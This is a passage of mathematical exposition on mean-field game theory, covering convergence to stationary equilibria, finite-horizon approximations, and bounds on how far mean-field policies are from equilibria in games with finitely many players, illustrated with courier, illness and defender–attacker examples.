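Under these assumptions, every limit point of a time-varying equilibrium is a stationary equilibrium. If there is only one stationary equilibrium, the population converges to it from any starting point.

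The proof finds a quantity that can only fall over time. First, Höfer adds two terms to the potential that measure how concentrated the distribution is:

Φ(μ) = F(μ) + ρν ∫ m log m dx + (ν²/2) ∫ |∇m|²/m dx,

where m is the density of μ. A distribution is a stationary equilibrium exactly when no small redistribution changes Φ to first order. Now let Q(t) be the average squared speed of the net flow of the population, after random movement in opposite directions has cancelled out. Along any equilibrium, the quantity L(t) = Φ(μ_t) − Q(t)/2 satisfies

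dL/dt = −ρQ(t).

L is bounded from below, so the total of Q over all time is finite. The distance that the distribution travels between times s and t is at most √(t − s) times the square root of the total of Q over that interval. The distance traveled over any window of fixed length therefore tends to zero as time passes. This rules out periodic equilibria, which other authors have constructed in some games without monotonicity. With ρ = 0, L would be constant and the argument would fail.

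The theorem does not guarantee convergence when there are several stationary equilibria. The population could, in principle, drift among them more and more slowly without converging to any of them.

Höfer applies the theorem to a model of synchronisation, in which players on a circle want to be close to one another. Suppose a player pays κ times the average of 1 − cos(distance) to the others. Let R measure alignment, from 0 for a uniform distribution to 1 if everyone is at the same point. A necessary condition that Höfer derives for stationary equilibria becomes

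κR² ≥ ν(ρ + ν) ∫ |m′|²/m dx.

The integral is at least R² by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If κ is below ν(ρ + ν), the condition can therefore hold only when R = 0. The integral is then also zero, so the distribution must be uniform. Players who care this little about alignment spread out evenly in the long run, whatever their initial distribution. The paper's own estimate extends this conclusion to all κ below the model's phase transition.

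This theory does not cover the defender–attacker game, which has two populations and discrete time and also lacks the symmetric effects that a potential requires. Symmetry means that if players in state A make state B less attractive, players in B must make A less attractive by the same amount. In this game, exposed defenders make attacking more attractive, but active attackers make being exposed less attractive.

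### Games that last long but end

If players follow an infinite-horizon equilibrium in a game that ends after T periods, they can gain little by deviating when T is large. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the rewards lost after period T are worth at most γ^T/(1 − γ) when discounted to the start, so no player can gain more than this by deviating. With γ = 0.9 and T = 50, the bound is about 0.05, compared with a maximum total reward of almost 10.

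Carmona, Tangpi and Zhang (2024), in *A Probabilistic Approach to Discounted Infinite Horizon and Invariant Mean Field Games*, prove a continuous-time version in which the error falls exponentially with the length of the game. Conversely, they show that as the horizon grows, the equilibria of finite-horizon games have limit points, each of which is an equilibrium of the infinite-horizon game. Under a weak form of Lasry and Lions's monotonicity, the convergence is exponentially fast. The finite- and infinite-horizon games in these results start from the same distribution, so the limit need not be stationary. Carmona and colleagues leave open whether infinite-horizon equilibria converge to the stationary one in their general setting.

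Two papers from 2026 connect finite games to stationary equilibria in discrete time with regularised payoffs. Aydın and Başar give convergence rates for several interacting populations, under a contraction condition like those that make iteration converge. For a single population, their condition covers every game in which the map iterated to find the stationary equilibrium is provably a contraction.

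Aydın and colleagues change what players receive at the end of the finite game. In the last week of an ordinary finite game, couriers have no reason to service a worn van because they will never drive it again. If we credit them with 50 for ending with a good van and 40 for a worn one, they behave as in the steady state until the end. We already know these final values in this example. In general, they depend on the distribution and hence on the equilibrium, so their algorithm searches for final Q-values that stay the same when we add one more period.

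This search works if the discount factor is small enough and iteration converges for the finite games. The second requirement is weaker than a contraction condition for the stationary game. The method can also handle games with several stationary equilibria if each choice of final values leads to only one solution.

### Finitely many players

The N-player version of the game has the same rewards and transition probabilities, but the empirical distribution z^N replaces z. Yardim and colleagues let every player's first state be an independent draw from the steady distribution z. Let J(π′, π) be a player's expected discounted reward from using π′ when all others use π. The exploitability of the mean-field policy π is

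max_π′ J(π′, π) − J(π, π),

the most that one player could gain by deviating alone. It would be zero in an exact equilibrium. The alternatives π′ may depend only on the player's own state.

In a population of N players, each player makes up 1/N of the distribution, so one player's deviation moves it slightly. The distribution also fluctuates randomly. In the illness example, random infections and recoveries add new noise with variance 0.19/N in each period near the steady state at one half. A fraction 0.75 of the old noise remains after each period, so the long-run variance is about 0.43/N. With 100 people, the share of ill people typically differs from one half by 6.5 percentage points. The fluctuations would be larger if the fraction were closer to 1. Eventually, everyone happens to be healthy at the same time, which ends the illness for good, but the expected time until this happens grows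 exponentially with N.

The couriers' town with weak demand shows the effect of a player's own weight in a finite population. A good van earns 13.5 minus 10 times the share of good vans, which is 60 percent in equilibrium, so it earns 7.5. With N couriers, a courier with a good van faces an expected share of 0.6 + 0.4/N, because their own van counts, and earns 7.5 − 4/N on average. Couriers were indifferent about servicing when a good van earned 7.5, so they now strictly prefer driving a worn van to servicing it. The best deviation, found by solving the Bellman equations, gains exactly 6/N on average. With 100 couriers, the gain is 0.06, compared with an average value of 28.75.

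In the defender–attacker game with N defenders and N attackers, the exploitability is zero for every N. Attackers do not react to any individual defender, and an exposed defender's loss is linear in the active share, so only the expected active share matters. This expected share is exactly 0.4 even with one attacker.

The result changes if defenders can see the current share of active attackers. Suppose an exposed defender observes this share once, repairs if it is above 40 percent, waits otherwise, and then returns to the equilibrium policy. With N attackers, the share typically differs from 40 percent by about 0.39/√N, and four ninths of that difference remains in the next period. The defender gains about 0.09/√N, or 0.009 with 100 attackers, and would gain more by observing the share every period.

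### A bound when the population map does not expand distances

Yardim and colleagues prove that the exploitability is at most of order (1 − γ)^(−3)/√N under two conditions. First, rewards and transition probabilities must change at most in proportion to changes in the distribution. Second, the population map must be non-expansive, which means that for any policy, two distributions never move further apart over a period.

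1. Let e_t be the expected distance between z^N and z in period t, and S the number of states. The initial draws give e_0 ≤ 2√(S/N). Each later period adds at most the same amount of new noise, plus at most 2/N because one player deviates. The map doesn't enlarge the distance that is already there, so e_t ≤ 2(t + 1)√(S/N) + 2t/N.
2. The player's reward in period t differs from its value in the infinite game by at most a constant times e_t. The player's own state can also follow a different path, because transition probabilities respond to the distribution. This effect accumulates, so it is at most a constant times e_0 + … + e_{t−1}, which grows like t².
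3. Discounting and adding up terms that grow like t² gives a multiple of 1/(1 − γ)³.
4. The player's payoffs from π and from the best deviation are therefore both within order (1 − γ)^(−3)/√N of their values in the infinite game. There, deviating brings no gain, so the gain in the finite game is at most the sum of the two errors.

The map is non-expansive whenever transition probabilities do not depend on the population, as for the couriers, the defenders and the attackers. It is also non-expansive for the customers who circle the lake, because their deviations from the steady state stay the same size. When transitions do not depend on the population, the bound also improves. The other players then move independently, so z^N is a new sample from z in every period. The noise therefore doesn't accumulate, and the cubic factor in the bound becomes 1/(1 − γ).

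The bound is generally very loose when players are patient. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no player can gain more than 1/(1 − γ) by deviating. Ignoring constants, the bound is below this trivial limit only if N exceeds (1 − γ)^(−4), which is 10,000 for γ = 0.9 and 100 million for γ = 0.99.

### A game in which the noise grows

Yardim and colleagues also show that without the non-expansive condition, the error can fall far more slowly than 1/√N. Their example has six states and two actions, A and B. In two of the states, left and right, a player chooses an action. In the next period, the player collects a reward in one of the other four states, one for each combination of side and action. The player then returns to left or right at random and chooses again.

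If a fraction q of the collecting players were on the left, each collecting player then goes right with probability ω(q) and left otherwise. The function ω is 0 up to q = 1/3, rises linearly to 1 at q = 2/3, and stays at 1. An even split reproduces itself because ω(1/2) = 1/2. But the slope there is 3, so each round of choosing and collecting can triple a small imbalance and move it to the other side.

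The main part of the reward depends on the sizes of the two sides:

- A pays the size of the player's own side divided by the size of the larger side.
- B pays the size of the opposite side divided by the size of the larger side.

With an even split, actions A and B both have a payoff of 1. A small bonus for the less popular action makes an even mixture of A and B the only equilibrium behaviour for players who are choosing.

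With finitely many players, the first split is uneven by about 1/√N. The imbalance grows each round until all the players who choose at the same time are on the same side. From then on, A gives a payoff of 1 and B gives 0, so a player who mixes gets half as much as one who always picks A. Even before that, picking A is better on average, because a random player is more likely to be on the larger side. If the larger side has a fraction 1/2 + d of the players, A's average payoff exceeds the mixture's by 2d²/(1/2 + d), which is at least 2d².

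To allow for noise along the way, the proof counts on the imbalance only doubling in each round. It then reaches full size after about ½ log₂N rounds, or log₂N periods. The gain from always picking A after that has a discount of

γ^(log₂N) = N^(−log₂(1/γ)).

The exploitability is at least of this order. For γ above 1/√2 ≈ 0.707, the exponent log₂(1/γ) is less than 1/2, so the exploitability falls more slowly than 1/√N. The table omits the bound's constant factor.

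| Discount factor γ | Exponent log₂(1/γ) | Bound for N = 10,000 | Growth in N that halves the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.322 | 0.05 | 9-fold |
| 0.9 | 0.152 | 0.25 | 96-fold |
| 0.95 | 0.074 | 0.51 | 12,000-fold |
| 0.99 | 0.0145 | 0.87 | 2^69-fold, or about 6 × 10^20 |

If the error were of order 1/√N, quadrupling N would roughly halve it in every row. For 10,000 players, 1/√N is 0.01.

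In the proof, the bonus for the less popular action shrinks exponentially with N, so the theorem describes a family of games, one for each N, rather than a single game with a growing number of players.

A similar game that lasts H periods is just as hard to approximate. Unless N is at least of order 2^H, a player can gain an amount proportional to H by deviating from the mean-field solution. Yardim and colleagues point out that a different policy, which doesn't change over time, is close to an equilibrium of the finite game when H is large compared with log N. Solving the mean-field game doesn't produce this policy because the sides never become uneven in an infinite population.

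### Why the limit theorem is still true

In 2018, Naci Saldi, Tamer Başar and Maxim Raginsky proved in "Markov–Nash Equilibria in Mean-Field Games with Discounted Cost" that mean-field equilibria are approximate equilibria of large finite games. Their theorem covers discounted games with time-varying policies. It assumes little more than continuity and some technical conditions, but doesn't give the rate at which the approximation improves as the number of players grows.

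The slow rate in the six-state example doesn't contradict such a result. Given a target accuracy, we can pick a period τ after which the discounted sum of all remaining rewards is very small. Up to that period, noise can grow only by a fixed, possibly large, factor, so with enough players it starts small enough that this growth doesn't matter. But if noise grows quickly and γ is close to 1, the number of players needed may be larger than any real population.

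Ghosh and Aggarwal state an error of order 1/N for their model with two types of agents. The 6/N in the courier example is of the same order. It comes from a player's own weight in the population, and the random fluctuations cancel out because income is linear in the share of good vans. An error of order 1/N is also plausible when rewards are smooth and departures from the steady state shrink, since fluctuations above and below the steady state then cancel except for terms of that order.

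In Ghosh and Aggarwal's cyber-security example, the term that links the two populations has a kink where their means are equal, as they nearly are in the simulation. With 100 agents of each type, sampling noise alone makes max{E(z_1) − E(z_2), 0} about 0.02 on average, even if the true means are equal. This average falls like 1/√N rather than 1/N, so it is still 0.002 with 10,000 agents of each type. An agent who is indifferent between resetting and waiting can gain an amount of the same order by deviating.

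### Equilibria of the finite game itself

Even when the mean-field policy is nearly an equilibrium of the finite game, that game may also have very different equilibria, as the example of players who punished defectors showed. Höfer and colleagues show that their games, in which players can respond to the current positions of all the others, can have several equilibria. There is only one if the time steps are short enough, because players then cannot change state much in a single step. This uniqueness result assumes a strictly convex cost of moving, but not monotonicity.

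Höfer and colleagues also prove that the equilibria of the finite games converge to the mean-field equilibrium as the number of players grows, but only for short time steps and short horizons. The theorem therefore does not apply to stationary equilibria, which are defined for games with an infinite horizon.
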